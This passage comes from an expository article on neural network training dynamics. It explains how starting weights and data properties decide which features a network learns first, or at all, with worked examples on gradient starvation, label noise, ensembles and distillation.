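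Suppose two features have strengths 0.8 and 0.6, and their best neurons start with squared overlaps of 0.008 and 0.012. These overlaps are plausible for 1,000 neurons in 1,000 dimensions. For exponent 4, the learning times are 19.5 and 17.4, so the network learns the weaker feature first. The loss drops by 0.6² = 0.36 of its starting value at time 17.4 and by 0.8² = 0.64 of it at time 19.5. The theorem also shows that these drops are abrupt. A feature's overlap stays close to zero until just before its learning time and is almost 1 just after it.

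The neurons in this network don't have to stay perpendicular, so elimination works differently. A neuron's weights stay short until their direction has almost settled. Then |w_j|² quickly grows to a, which cancels that feature's term in the error, and the other neurons that were turning towards the same feature lose their signal. Ren and colleagues contrast this with earlier work that trained the first layer separately and left learned features in the objective. Its guarantees needed a number of neurons that grew exponentially as the weakest feature became weaker. When both layers are trained together, it is enough to have only logarithmically more neurons than features to be learned.

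The theorem predicts the exact matching between neurons and features, so it needs strict conditions. The best score must be separated from every other score, and with many neuron-feature pairs, some scores are bound to be close. When there are more neurons than features, the required input dimension includes a factor of (width² × number of features / allowed failure probability)⁸. For ten features, 100 neurons and a failure probability of 10%, that factor alone is about 10⁴⁸. The simulations used far smaller dimensions, so the result is best read as a description of the mechanism.

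The learning rate must also be small, because each step uses a random example that pushes the overlaps slightly off course. Earlier proofs for a single feature kept these disturbances small enough to determine the learning time up to a constant factor. That is too imprecise to predict the order of many features, because two candidates may differ by far less. Ren and colleagues therefore scale the learning rate with the square of the gap between scores. At larger learning rates, the sequence of examples could presumably determine which of two closely scored candidates is learned first, so the starting weights alone would no longer predict the full order.

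### Distant features keep their order, neighbours often swap

When there are many features, their strengths are likely to span a wide range. Ren and colleagues analyze strengths that follow a power law, where the k-th strongest feature has a strength proportional to k^(−β) with β > ½. The network learns this feature at a time proportional to k^β, up to logarithmic factors. For β = 0.8, the value in their simulations, the tenth feature takes about 6 times as long to learn as the first, and the hundredth about 40 times as long.

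With high probability, the squared overlaps that decide the order in which features are learned all lie between about ln(P)/d and (ln d)²/d. These bounds differ only by logarithmic factors, so changing the seed can move a learning time only within a narrow range, whereas the features' strengths can differ by any amount.

The chance of an order flip depends on how far apart the two features are in the ranking. The table below assumes 1,000 neurons, information exponent 4 and β = 0.8. It compares each feature's best starting overlap by numerical integration and ignores competition between features for the same neuron.

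| Features compared | Ratio of strengths | Chance that the weaker comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 1.74 | 2% |
| 10th and 11th | 1.08 | 39% |
| 10th and 15th | 1.38 | 11% |
| 10th and 20th | 1.74 | 2% |
| 100th and 101st | 1.01 | 49% |
| 100th and 200th | 1.74 | 2% |

The chance that two features swap order depends on the ratio of their ranks, not the difference between them. The first two features almost always arrive in order of strength, but the hundredth and hundred-and-first are nearly equally likely to arrive in either order. The hundredth feature has at least a one-in-ten chance of swapping with each of the roughly 80 features ranked between 67th and 150th, but it hardly ever arrives before the tenth. The data thus determine the broad order, and the starting weights determine the order among features of similar strength.

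These swaps barely change the loss. When the network learns the k-th feature, the remaining loss is roughly the sum of the squared strengths of all later features, which is proportional to k^(1−2β). Since k grows as t^(1/β), the loss falls as t^(−(2β−1)/β), or t^(−0.75) for β = 0.8. The many sudden drops add up to a smooth curve. If the tenth and eleventh features swap places, the loss changes by less than 0.2% of its starting value, and only between their two learning times. Two runs could therefore have nearly the same loss curve but learn hundreds of features in noticeably different orders.

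Ren and colleagues compared this theory with gradient descent on networks of different widths, using 1,024 features in 2,048 dimensions. They trained on the exact average loss to remove sampling noise. The loss curve showed individual steps early in training and was close to a power law later. When the width is chosen optimally for each amount of computation, the theory predicts that the loss falls as computation to the power −1/3. The measured slope was slightly steeper, which they attribute to the finite number of features. The simulations support the smooth overall curve, but they do not test how often two neighbouring features swap.

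### Equally strong features in group arithmetic

Modular addition is an extreme case, because its frequencies can all be equally strong. He and colleagues showed that each neuron then settles on one frequency, and which one depends on the neuron's starting weights. Their paper *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to a much larger family of tasks.

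In mathematics, a group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two into a third. Examples are the hours on a clock face, combined by addition, and the rotations of a solid, combined by performing one after another. The network receives two elements and has to output their combination. The features are the group's *irreducible representations*. Each assigns a matrix to every element, so that combining elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. Irreducible means that the representation can't be broken down into smaller ones. For modular addition, the matrices are 1 × 1 and their entries form the familiar waves. If the order of combination matters, as with rotations, some of the matrices are larger.

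For any finite group, the paper proves that from almost every random start each neuron ends with a single representation (together with its complex conjugate). The proof assumes a squared activation and weight vectors held at length 1, and it approximates the loss by its form for small outputs.

To see how one representation wins, take a group in which the order of combination doesn't matter. Assume that the matching waves in a neuron's input and output weights start equally large and in phase. Let α be the size of the leading wave and r its ratio to some other wave. Keeping the weights at length 1 shrinks all waves by the same percentage, so this effect cancels out of the ratio, which leaves

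dr/dt = constant·α·(r − 1)

Any lead therefore grows, and the wave that starts largest always comes to dominate. A narrow lead delays this only slightly. The paper's bound on the time needed to reach a ratio of 100 is proportional to ln(99/0.1) ≈ 6.9 for a 10% lead and ln(99/0.01) ≈ 9.2 for a 1% lead.

Assuming that the waves start in phase simplifies the real race. The earlier work on modular addition suggests that phases settle early. If the input and output waves start at the same size, then by the time the output wave has doubled, the sine of the misalignment angle has fallen to 1/14 of its starting value. But a badly aligned wave is delayed while it aligns, so misalignment still affects which wave wins.

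Random starting weights give no wave an advantage on average. For groups of this kind with an odd number of elements, He and colleagues prove that very wide networks end with equal shares of neurons for all non-trivial representations. In an experiment with a 15-element group and 1,024 neurons, the shares were nearly equal. As in the earlier experiment with n = 23, the seed barely affects the final set of frequencies in a wide network. The order in which the frequencies first appear should still differ from seed to seed, since the early equations give none of them an advantage, but He and colleagues did not measure that order.

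In experiments on the 24 ways of rearranging four objects, representations with larger matrices won more often, even though the quantity that training increases, which the paper calls energy, can reach a higher value with a small representation. He and colleagues attribute this to the starting weights. A d × d representation has d² coefficients, and after normalisation its typical squared starting size is proportional to d. A 3 × 3 representation therefore starts with about three times the squared size of a 1 × 1 representation, and competition during training amplifies this head start. Each neuron's random starting weights determine which representation it learns, with odds set by the structure of the task.

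*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) describes a similar process. At first the neurons learn independently, and each one climbs an energy function in which each peak corresponds to a single representation. For addition modulo an odd number n, all the peaks have the same height, n/16. For even n, the wave that alternates between +1 and −1 has a peak twice as high, but the other peaks remain, and a neuron that starts on the slope of a lower peak will usually climb that one. Later the neurons begin to interact. Tian proves that once some neurons have learned part of the features, the gradient shifts towards the missing features, much as greedy maximum selection removes a row after each match.

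The equal strengths in modular addition come from how the numbers are encoded. Kunin and colleagues encoded each number as a shifted copy of a pattern made of three waves with coefficients 10, 5 and 2.5, so their network learned the waves in a fixed order, from the largest coefficient to the smallest.

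## How noise and sparsity in the data change the race

The calculations so far mostly took each feature's strength as given. A single formula combines a feature's frequency and size into that strength. The formula also covers several kinds of noise, because gradient descent acts on a faint trace, or on the random noise in a single picture, as it does on any other feature.

### Rare strong features and common weak ones

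Sparsity means that each example contains only a few of all possible features. Suppose a feature appears in a fraction f of a class's examples, in one patch and at size a (f is a frequency here, not the network's output). If the activation behaves like z^q for small z, the signal strength is roughly

S = f·a^q

The patch is a·v, so a neuron with overlap u receives the input a·u. At that input, the activation's slope is proportional to (a·u)^(q−1). The gradient multiplies this slope by the patch, which adds another factor of a. The formula is Allen-Zhu and Li's definition of strength, applied to a feature that is sometimes absent.

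Suppose wheels appear in 80% of car pictures at size 1, and a large badge appears in 10% of them at size 2.

| Power q | Strength of wheels | Strength of badge | First from equal starting overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | wheels |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | tie |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | badge |

On the same pictures, the network tends to learn the common feature first at q = 2 and the rare one first at q = 4. At q = 3, either is equally likely to come first. The seed can still reverse the order at q = 4, where the earlier calculation for a strength ratio of 2 puts wheels first in about 7% of runs with 100 neurons per class.

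Spreading a feature over several patches weakens it. If the badge covers two patches at size 1 each, instead of one patch at size 2, its strength at q = 4 drops from 1.6 to 0.2.

Halving the frequency of every feature doubles all the take-off times but leaves the odds of a flip unchanged. Lower frequency can still affect the final result, because features that rarely appear together rarely share an error. In the extreme case, the two-neuron example with one feature per picture, the network learned both features.

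Sparsity also protects features in Allen-Zhu and Li's proof. Wheels sometimes appear in pictures of other classes, and these pictures push the car neurons away from wheels. At the start, the push towards wheels is about 1/k, the share of pictures that show cars, where k is the number of classes. The push away is at most about s/k², because wheels appear in a fraction s/k of the other pictures and the network gives the car class a probability of 1/k on each. With 1,000 classes and s = 4, the push away is at most about 0.4% as strong as the push towards wheels. If wheels appeared at full size in every picture of every class, the two pushes would cancel, and wheels would not help predict the label.

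### Frequent and infrequent features without labels

Contrastive learning trains a network without labels. The network receives two versions of the same example, and the loss falls when its outputs for this pair are similar and its outputs for unrelated examples differ. Liao, Zhou and colleagues analysed how feature frequency affects this kind of training in *On the Training Dynamics of Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Feature Distributions* (2025). Their network has an attention layer with fixed weights, followed by neurons that output zero for small inputs, whether positive or negative.

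In the first of three training stages, a neuron's overlap with feature j grows by a factor of at least about 1 + ε_j·C·log d, where ε_j is the feature's frequency, d is the number of features and C is a constant. The data alone determine this minimum factor, regardless of the starting overlap, as in a linear network.

The starting weights matter in the second stage, when "lucky" neurons specialise. A neuron is lucky if its starting overlap with one feature clearly exceeds its overlaps with the others. To specialise in a rare feature, a neuron needs a larger lead, and large leads are uncommon among Gaussian overlaps. Let R be the ratio of the highest feature frequency to the lowest. With m neurons, the theorem guarantees about m/d^(R²) specialised neurons for each feature, and it allows any one neuron to mix as many as about d^(1 − 1/R²) features. The square in the exponent comes from the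 tail of the Gaussian distribution, as in the estimate of flips in wide networks. The table uses 100 features and a million neurons, and ignores constants.

| Ratio of frequencies R | Guaranteed specialised neurons per feature | Most features mixed in one neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 32 | 13 |
| 2 | none | 32 |

A rare feature also ends up smaller in a neuron's weights, roughly in proportion to its frequency. Liao and colleagues simulated 30 neurons with five common features and four rare ones, and they display the weights of 13 neurons. Twelve of these 13 aligned most closely with a common feature. The highest squared cosine between a neuron's weights and a feature was 0.37 for a common feature and 0.16 for a rare one.

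Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data*, add a method that helps the rare features. In every pass through the data, they switch off the neurons with the smallest weights, compute the gradient without them, and then update all neurons. Neurons for rare features have small weights, so the method switches them off most often. Examples with rare features then have a higher loss and contribute more to the gradient. In the paper's analysis, this can bring rare features up to the same order of magnitude as common ones.

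Frequency therefore affects both the learning time and the final result in this model. Neither paper compares the learning order across seeds, but the first-stage growth suggests that a rare feature would seldom overtake a much more common one.

### When noise is easier to learn than the features

In contrastive learning, noise can win outright. Wen and Li (2021), in *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, study inputs of the form

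x = Mz + ξ

The columns of M are d perpendicular features. Each entry of the list z is −1, 0 or 1, and almost all are 0. The Gaussian noise ξ affects every direction of a much larger space. This way of describing data is called sparse coding.

With 1,000 features in a million-dimensional space, and ignoring constants, a typical example contains two features with a combined length of about 1.4, while the noise has a length of about 51. But along any single feature direction, the noise is only about 0.05, compared with 1 for a feature that is present. A network that had already learned the features could easily detect which ones are present.

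If the two versions of an example are identical, they share the same noise. The noise then contributes about 2,600 to their inner product, compared with about 2 from the features. Wen and Li prove that a network trained this way mostly learns the noise.

The remedy is a random mask, which keeps a random half of the coordinates in one version and the other half in the second. The noise in the two halves is independent, so a neuron aligned with a noise direction gives unrelated responses to the two versions. But each feature extends over nearly all coordinates, so a neuron aligned with a feature responds to both versions in the same way. With this mask, the network provably learns the sparse features.

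Wen and Li found a similar effect in experiments on CIFAR-10 photographs. The network kept a mixture of colour features when they only cropped and resized the pictures, but learned edges and shapes much better when they also distorted the colours. Augmentation changes the final result here because it determines which regularities the two versions of each picture have in common.

### Weak traces of features

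Feature noise consists of weak traces of features in parts of the input where they carry no information about the label. In Allen-Zhu and Li's multi-view data with 100 classes, a picture has P = 10,000 patches and traces of size up to γ = 0.001.

The strength formula also applies to traces. A feature of size γ in P patches has strength P·γ^q, compared with 1 for a feature of size 1 in one patch.

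| Power q | Combined strength of the traces |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 |

A linear classifier corresponds to q = 1, where the traces outweigh the real feature. The classifier cannot subtract the traces as a constant, because Allen-Zhu and Li allow them to vary freely from picture to picture. Low-degree polynomials also fail, because they cannot be both nearly flat for tiny inputs and nearly linear for large ones.

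The smoothed ReLU has both properties. With q = 4 and a threshold of 0.2, a neuron that has fully learned a feature outputs about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ in response to one trace. All 10,000 traces together add 3 × 10⁻⁷ to its output, while the real feature adds 0.85. The traces also barely affect the race, because they change a feature's strength by about one part in a hundred million. So for q ≥ 3, feature noise at this level doesn't change the learning times or the odds of a flip.

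### Learning the signal before memorising the noise

Each example also contains random noise of its own. Since the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular, each one resembles a feature that appears in a single example. Suppose a class has n examples, all with the same signal of length A, and each with its own noise vector of length L. The formula f·a^q gives a strength of A^q for the signal and L^q/n for each noise vector. Writing SNR for the signal-to-noise ratio A/L, the signal is stronger if

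n·SNR^q > 1

This condition is a rough estimate that leaves out constants and logarithms. With 1,000 examples and noise five times as long as the signal, the left-hand side is 40 for q = 2, 8 for q = 3, 1.6 for q = 4 and 0.32 for q = 5. A higher power favours long noise vectors, just as it favoured the large, rare badge. More examples favour the signal, because every example pushes the weights towards the signal, while only one pushes them towards any given noise vector.

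The change from learning to memorising is gradual, because the seed gives each noise vector its own starting overlaps. In the example with q = 4, the signal is 1.6 times as strong as any one noise vector. Numerical integration suggests that a network with ten neurons per class would still memorise about a third of the examples before learning the signal. This estimate ignores that memorised examples stop contributing to the signal's growth.

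The same reasoning gives how fast the network in Allen-Zhu and Li's proof memorises its leftover single-view examples, which contain the winning feature only at the small size ρ. The noise in such an example enters the weights at a rate of about (η/N)·ρ^(q−1) per step, where η is the learning rate and N is the number of training examples. The factor 1/N appears because only this one example pushes the weights in that direction, and ρ^(q−1) appears because the activation has a smaller slope when the feature is faint. For ρ = 0.4 and q = 4, memorising takes about 16 times as long as it would with the feature at full size. Memorising these examples removes the error that would otherwise keep pushing the network towards the other feature, but it does not affect which feature won the race.

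### Wrong labels

Label noise means that some training examples have the wrong label. In a task with two classes, a mislabelled example initially pushes the network away from the signal as strongly as a correctly labelled one pushes towards it. If 20% of the labels are wrong, 80% of the examples push towards the signal and 20% push away. The net push is then 60% as strong as it would be with correct labels, and the network takes about 1.7 times as long to start learning the signal quickly. The push towards each example's own noise stays the same, so memorising becomes easier relative to learning the signal.

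Label errors that affect all features equally delay every feature without changing the odds of a flip, but errors concentrated on one feature change those odds. Suppose wheels and headlights are otherwise equally strong, and 20% of the examples with wheels have the wrong label. For q = 4 and 100 neurons per class, the chance that the network learns wheels first falls from 50% to about 14%.

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a two-layer ReLU network throughout training on data with some wrong labels. Each example has one patch with the signal, whose sign gives the true class, and one patch of Gaussian noise. Because an ordinary ReLU has a slope of 1, the response to the signal initially grows in proportion to A², and the response to an example's own noise in proportion to L²/n. The paper assumes that n·SNR² is of constant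 order, which makes these two rates comparable. This assumption does not mark a general boundary between learning and memorising.

In the first stage, the network learns mainly the signal. By the end of this stage, it assigns every example to its true class, including the mislabelled ones. In the second stage, the remaining error comes mostly from the mislabelled examples, and the network memorises the noise in a fixed share of them until it reproduces their wrong labels. The test error is then at least half the rate of wrong labels, or half the lower rate if the two classes have different rates.

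That bound depends on an unusual test set, in which each example reuses a noise patch from the training set with fresh noise added. The reused patches represent irrelevant details that recur in practice, such as backgrounds, and memorising them directly causes test errors. The paper also proves that stopping training after the first stage keeps the test error low.

In *Random Feature Amplification*, Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2023) found a similar first stage with much weaker noise in the inputs. Their data form four clusters, centred at μ₁, −μ₁, μ₂ and −μ₂. The first two clusters belong to one class and the last two to the other, so no straight boundary separates the classes. An adversary may change a small, fixed share of the labels. After a few steps of gradient descent, the network predicts the original label of every training example, including those whose labels were changed.

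The proof relies on a large first step. At the start, a typical neuron's correlation with a cluster centre is only about 1/√d, or 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. One step raises it to a constant that does not shrink as d grows. With an ordinary ReLU, this step barely amplifies a small initial lead, so the seed mainly determines which cluster each neuron aligns with. Neurons for all four clusters become strongly aligned in the same step, so there is hardly any learning order for a different seed to change.

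### Random batches as a tie-breaker

Most training runs compute each step from a small random batch of examples, so the gradient fluctuates around its average. A simple model adds this fluctuation to the power-law race:

u ← u + η·(S·u^(p−1) + τξ)

Here ξ is a fresh standard Gaussian number at each step, and τ is the size of the fluctuation. A disturbance matters most early on, because a change made when the overlap has reached u is worth only (u₀/u)^(p−1) times as much as the same change at the starting value u₀. Adding up all the disturbances with these weights shows that they have the same effect as a random change in the starting overlap, with a relative size of about

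τ·√(η / ((3p − 4)·S·u₀^p))

For p = 3, S = 1, u₀ = 0.01, τ = 0.01 and η = 0.0001, this is about 4.5%. If one of two equally strong features starts 3% ahead, random batches reverse the order in about a third of runs. If it starts 20% ahead, they reverse it in about one run in a thousand. Larger batches and smaller learning rates both narrow the range of leads that random batches often reverse. Narrowing it tenfold takes batches a hundred times larger or a learning rate a hundred times smaller.

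Ren and colleagues' theorem on two-layer networks follows the same rule, with a learning rate that scales with the square of the gap between scores. In the noisy-tensor model of Ben Arous and colleagues, the rule also gives the amount of data required. The starting overlaps are about 1/√N, the signal is proportional to √N and the noise in each step is of order 1. Preserving a relative gap of g between two starting overlaps requires a learning rate below about g²·N^(−(p−1)/2). Training then takes at least about N^(p−2)/g² steps, and it needs the same number of observations because each step uses a new one. For p = 3, N = 1,000 and a gap of 10%, that is about 100,000 observations, ignoring constants. The dependence on N matches their theorem, which requires somewhat more than N^(p−2) observations.

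Researchers can also add noise on purpose, by drawing new random errors for the labels at every step. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, show that such errors can move a network out of the regime where its weights barely change. Consider a neuron with input weights w and output weight a. Under gradient flow, |w|² − a² stays constant. A step of finite size η changes it by

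η²r²·(a²|x|² − (w·x)²)

where r is the error on the current example. In a wide network the output weights start small, so this change is usually negative and the input weights shrink. Without label noise, r approaches zero as the network fits the data, and the shrinking stops. With errors of size σ in the labels, it continues at a rate of about η²σ² per step. Every neuron leaves the regime after a number of steps proportional to √(log m)/(σ²η²√m), and the neurons then turn towards the correct solution.

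Zhang, Zhou and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, randomly changing 5% to 20% of the labels at each training step, and test accuracy rose by about 1.5 percentage points. They did not study the order in which the network learned features, but once a network has left the lazy regime, the kernel at the start of training no longer determines that order.

### More features than neurons

Trained weights can look random even with unlimited training data in which all features are equivalent. One example is a network trained to remove a little noise from a list of d numbers, two or three of which were 1 and the rest 0 before the noise was added. Each position in the list is a feature, and all features are equally frequent and equally strong.

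If the hidden layer has more neurons than there are features, each neuron can handle at most one feature. In informal experiments, the trained weights then took only a few distinct values. With 3,072 features and 1,024 neurons, the input weights still formed clusters near 0 or 1.5 in size, but each weight's cluster looked random, and the values within each cluster were scattered.

The likely cause is what physicists call *frustration*. If three magnets form a triangle and each tends to point the opposite way from its neighbours, at least one pair must point the same way. Similarly, 3,072 vectors cannot all be at right angles to each other in 1,024 dimensions, so some features must interfere with others. Many irregular arrangements are about equally good, and the interference differs from feature to feature, which shifts each weight slightly.

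Since the data do not favour any feature, the arrangement a run reaches must depend on its starting weights or its random batches. This does not show that the learning order also varies, because two runs could end with quite different weights and still have learned all the features at about the same time. The experiments examined finished weights and did not measure learning times. Greedy maximum selection cannot be used to infer the order either, because it assigns each feature to a single neuron, but here many neurons share each feature.

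## Whether the feature that loses the race is learned late or never

After a network learns one feature first, it can still learn the other if doing so would reduce the remaining error. This is the case when each feature explains its own part of the target. An order flip is then temporary, since two seeds that learn the features in different orders still end with the same ones. If the features are redundant, meaning that either is enough for the right answer, learning one removes the error that would have led the network to learn the other, and the flip is permanent.

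### Separate targets under the squared loss

Suppose a network estimates how far a car's price lies above or below the average. Expensive wheels add 1 to the correct answer and cheap ones subtract 1. Headlights do the same, independently of the wheels. One neuron responds only to the wheels, with overlap u₁, and another only to the headlights, with overlap u₂. The activation is σ(z) = z³/3, this time for negative z too, and the output weights stay at 1.

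Because wheels and headlights vary independently, the squared loss splits into two terms:

½(1 − u₁³/3)² + ½(1 − u₂³/3)²

Gradient flow then gives du_k/dt = (1 − u_k³/3)·u_k² for the overlap u_k with each feature k, and neither feature's equation contains the other's overlap. If the overlap starts at 0.10 for wheels and 0.05 for headlights, it reaches ½ at about time 8 for wheels and time 18 for headlights. Swapping the starting values swaps these times. By time 25, the network is right on every car in either run and both overlaps are about 1.44, so the finished networks no longer show which feature was learned first.

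The two-layer network of Ren and colleagues is also of this kind. Each feature adds its own term to the target, so the features learned late still have error left to reduce.

### A shared target under the cross-entropy loss

Now the network only has to sort cars into expensive and cheap ones, and every expensive car has both expensive wheels and expensive headlights. Under the cross-entropy loss,

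du_k/dt = g·u_k²,  where g = 1 − (probability of the right answer)

The earlier example with both features in every picture used the squared loss, and training stopped once the output was exactly right. With the cross-entropy loss, the headlights still never catch up, even though the loss never reaches zero. Both overlaps share the same g, so 1/u again falls by the same amount for both. For wheels, 1/u starts at 10 and can fall by at most 10, however long training lasts. For headlights, it starts at 20, so it never falls below 10, and the headlight overlap can at most double.

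| Probability of the right answer | Time | Wheel overlap | Headlight overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| 99% | 24 | 2.40 | 0.096 |
| 99.99% | about 160 | 3.02 | 0.097 |
| 99.9999% | about 7,800 | 3.46 | 0.097 |

If the wheels of an expensive car are hidden, the finished network gives the right answer a probability of about 50.01%.

Many data sets lie between these two cases. Suppose the wheels are hidden in 1% of the training pictures. Once the network has learned wheels, only those pictures still push it towards headlights, so it learns headlights at about time 1,700, roughly a hundred times later than wheels. This assumes that the network can't fit those pictures any other way. A large network can also memorise them, and then it may never learn headlights. By the earlier rough rule, the network learns the feature instead of memorising only if n·SNR^q is above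 1, where n is now the number of pictures that still have an error. With four such pictures and q = 4, noise 1.5 times as long as the feature is enough to make the network memorise them instead.

### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, gave this effect the name *gradient starvation*. They describe frequent features that keep a network from learning rarer but equally informative ones. For a two-layer ReLU network with balanced starting weights, they also derive how the score c for an input x grows under the cross-entropy loss:

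dc/dt = 2|x|·c/(1 + e^c)

This is the exponential case, p = 2, with a factor that shrinks as the network becomes confident. If two features of sizes 2 and 1 share one error and both contributions start at 0.0001, the equation gives a contribution of 4.6 (a probability of 99%) for the stronger feature after it has grown by a factor of 46,000. By then the weaker contribution has grown by only the square root of that factor, to 0.02. It has no upper limit this time, but doubling it again would take over 100,000 times as long as all the training so far. In practice the network never learns the weaker feature, and the data determine which feature that is.

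*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves that, in the neural tangent kernel regime with weight decay, the stronger of two weakly coupled features starves the weaker. Features are weakly coupled if some examples contain a little of both. The paper defines starvation as happening when making one feature stronger lowers the trained network's response to the other. The loss in this regime is convex, so starvation does not require a race between random starting weights. With p ≥ 3, those weights help decide which feature starves.

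The paper's main illustration is a ReLU network with 500 hidden neurons that separates two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not change this.

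Replacing weight decay with a penalty on the squared outputs did help the network learn the second feature. The penalty gives every example a finite best output. If the dominant feature is large in some examples and small in others, it cannot produce that output in every example by itself, so the second feature becomes useful again. The penalty would not help in the car example, where wheels have the same size in every picture and can produce the best output alone.

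A feature can also stay unlearned even when many examples contain no other feature. Wen and Li (2022), in *The Mechanism of Prediction Head in Non-contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, study a variant of contrastive learning that does not require different outputs for unrelated examples. Half of their examples contain only a strong feature and half only a weak one. The loss is computed separately for each neuron, with no penalty when two neurons learn the same feature. Wen and Li prove that both neurons in their network learn the strong feature.

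The usual remedy is a prediction head, a small trainable layer that mixes the neurons' outputs for one of the two versions. Once one neuron has learned the strong feature, the head supplies it to the other neuron's output. In the proof, this means the second neuron doesn't have to learn the strong feature too, and it learns the weak one faster.

### Recovering the missing features by averaging

In Allen-Zhu and Li's multi-view data, the leftover examples are too few to teach the second feature, and a single network has an error of about 0.5μ on new examples, where μ is the share of single-view examples. Their Theorem 2 shows that an ensemble, which averages the outputs of networks trained from different seeds, has an error of at most 0.001μ if it contains enough networks (a power of log k for k classes).

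Averaging works because the networks lack different features. When a car shows only its headlights, a network without the headlight feature adds little to any class's score, so the networks that have the feature determine the result. If the two features of each class are equally strong, the probability that all ten networks in an ensemble lack a given feature is 1/1,024.

An ensemble can recover a feature only if at least one of its networks learns it, and this is less likely for the weaker of two unequal features. At a strength ratio of 2 and with 100 neurons per class, a network learned the weaker feature in about 7% of classes. At that rate, all ten networks in an ensemble would miss it in 48% of classes, leaving an error of about 0.24μ. Reducing that share to 1% would take about 64 networks.

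### Why soft labels restore the missing feature

Knowledge distillation trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another model, the teacher. These outputs are called soft labels because they can be split between classes, for example 90% cat and 10% car. In Theorem 3 of Allen-Zhu and Li, the teacher is the ensemble, and the student starts from fresh random weights and uses the same training examples. The student's error is also at most 0.001μ for at least 90% of the training steps up to a fixed time.

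Like any single network, the student has enough capacity to learn both features of every class, but training on ordinary labels doesn't push it to learn the second one. In the paper's thought experiment, every picture of class 1 also contains one of class 2's features, v₃ or v₄, at weight 0.1. The ensemble has learned all four features, so its scores for classes 1 and 2 are in the ratio 2 to 0.1. A student that has learned v₃ but not v₄ gives class 2 a score of 0 whenever the faint feature is v₄. It still classifies the picture correctly, so ordinary labels don't correct this score. Soft labels reflect the ensemble's nonzero score for class 2, so the student can match them only by learning v₄.

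Soft labels therefore give redundant features separate targets. A cat's eyes and ears appear together in most cat pictures, but a car picture may contain a faint trace of one without the other. The theorem's training rule uses these traces by raising the student's probability for a class wherever it is below the teacher's.

Theorem 4 covers self-distillation, in which the teacher is a single network of the same kind as the student. The trained student continues training to match the teacher, which started from another seed, and ends with the features of both networks. If each network was equally likely to learn either of a class's two features, they learned different features in half of the classes, so the student has both features there. It still lacks one feature in the other half, and its error is at most 0.26μ.

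This theorem assumes that the two features of a class are almost equally strong. If both networks learn the weaker feature in only 7% of classes, the same reasoning gives an error of about 0.43μ, so self-distillation helps much less.

### The experiments on photographs

Allen-Zhu and Li tested these predictions on several ResNets. The following accuracies are for ResNet-28-2 on CIFAR-100.

| Training | Test accuracy |
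|---|---|
| One network, mean of ten seeds | 76.38% |
| Average of the ten networks | 81.13% |
| Ten networks trained jointly as one | 73.18% |
| One student of the ten-network ensemble | 79.03% |
| One student of a single network | 78.12% |

The theory predicts that a student of the ensemble should gain nearly everything that averaging gains, and that self-distillation should gain half. Here they gained 56% and 37%, so the ranking matches the prediction but both gains were smaller. Across the paper's six ResNets on CIFAR-100, students of the ensemble achieved between 40% and 84% of the gain from averaging, with the largest shares in the widest networks. Limited capacity may therefore explain part of the shortfall.

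Ten students of the same ensemble also resembled one another more than the original networks did. Averaging them raised accuracy by 1.4 points, from 78.94% to 80.35%, compared with 4.7 points for networks trained on ordinary labels. This fits the idea that each student has already learned most of the features and has few left to gain from the others.

Kernel models gained almost nothing from distillation. On CIFAR-10, a student distilled from the kernel ensemble described earlier reached 64.6% accuracy, compared with 64.4% for the best single model. A student whose fixed features don't include those the ensemble uses cannot learn them by matching the ensemble's outputs.

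The earlier experiment that trained new upper layers on some of a frozen ResNet's channels also measured the gain from averaging. With ResNet-28-2, eight new upper blocks learned to classify from 64 channels. In one version, each block received a different set of eight channels. In another, all the blocks received the same eight channels, each an average of eight original ones.

| Input to each upper block | Mean accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the average |
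|---|---|---|
| All 64 channels | 76.1% | 79.6% |
| A different 8 channels | 69.2% | 78.2% |
| The same 8 averaged channels | 68.9% | 72.9% |

Single networks did about equally well with either reduced input, but averaging networks helped far more when each network had seen different channels. Different parts of the input evidently contain complementary information about the class, which is a condition for multi-view data. But the experiment created the differences between networks by splitting the channels, so it does not show that random starting weights would produce such differences.

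Averaging failed on artificial data with Gaussian inputs and labels from small random networks. Allen-Zhu and Li tried many versions, with and without label noise, and trained several kinds of network. The ensemble of ten networks rarely beat its best member by as much as one percentage point, and it often did slightly worse. Different seeds are therefore not enough to make averaging useful; in the theory, the data must also contain redundant features.

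All these experiments compare finished networks, and none measured when a network learned a feature, so they can detect permanent differences but not temporary flips. Two networks trained on Gaussian data might learn their features in very different orders and still gain nothing from averaging, because both end up with the same features. The gains on CIFAR are only indirect evidence of a race early in training.

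### A dispute about self-distillation

If each round of self-distillation added the features of a newly initialised network, repeated rounds should keep helping. With balanced features, the error from missing features would halve each round, from 0.5μ to 0.25μ, 0.125μ and 0.0625μ. But Allen-Zhu and Li found that repeated rounds brought only very small further gains.

Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022) raised this as an objection to the multi-view explanation in *Revisiting Self-Distillation*. They ran three rounds of self-distillation with two kinds of image network on CIFAR-10, varying the data augmentation and the weight given to the true labels. The first round raised mean accuracy in 11 of 12 settings, but accuracy rose in every round in only two. One ResNet-18 went from 95.57% to 95.80% after the first round, then to 95.58% after the second and 95.62% after the third.

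If accuracy rises by 0.23 points in the first round, the theory predicts gains of about 0.12 and 0.06 points in the next two. These are no larger than the typical spread between runs, so failing to see them would prove little. But in all six settings without strong augmentation, accuracy fell in the second round, usually by about 0.2 points, which the theory does not predict.

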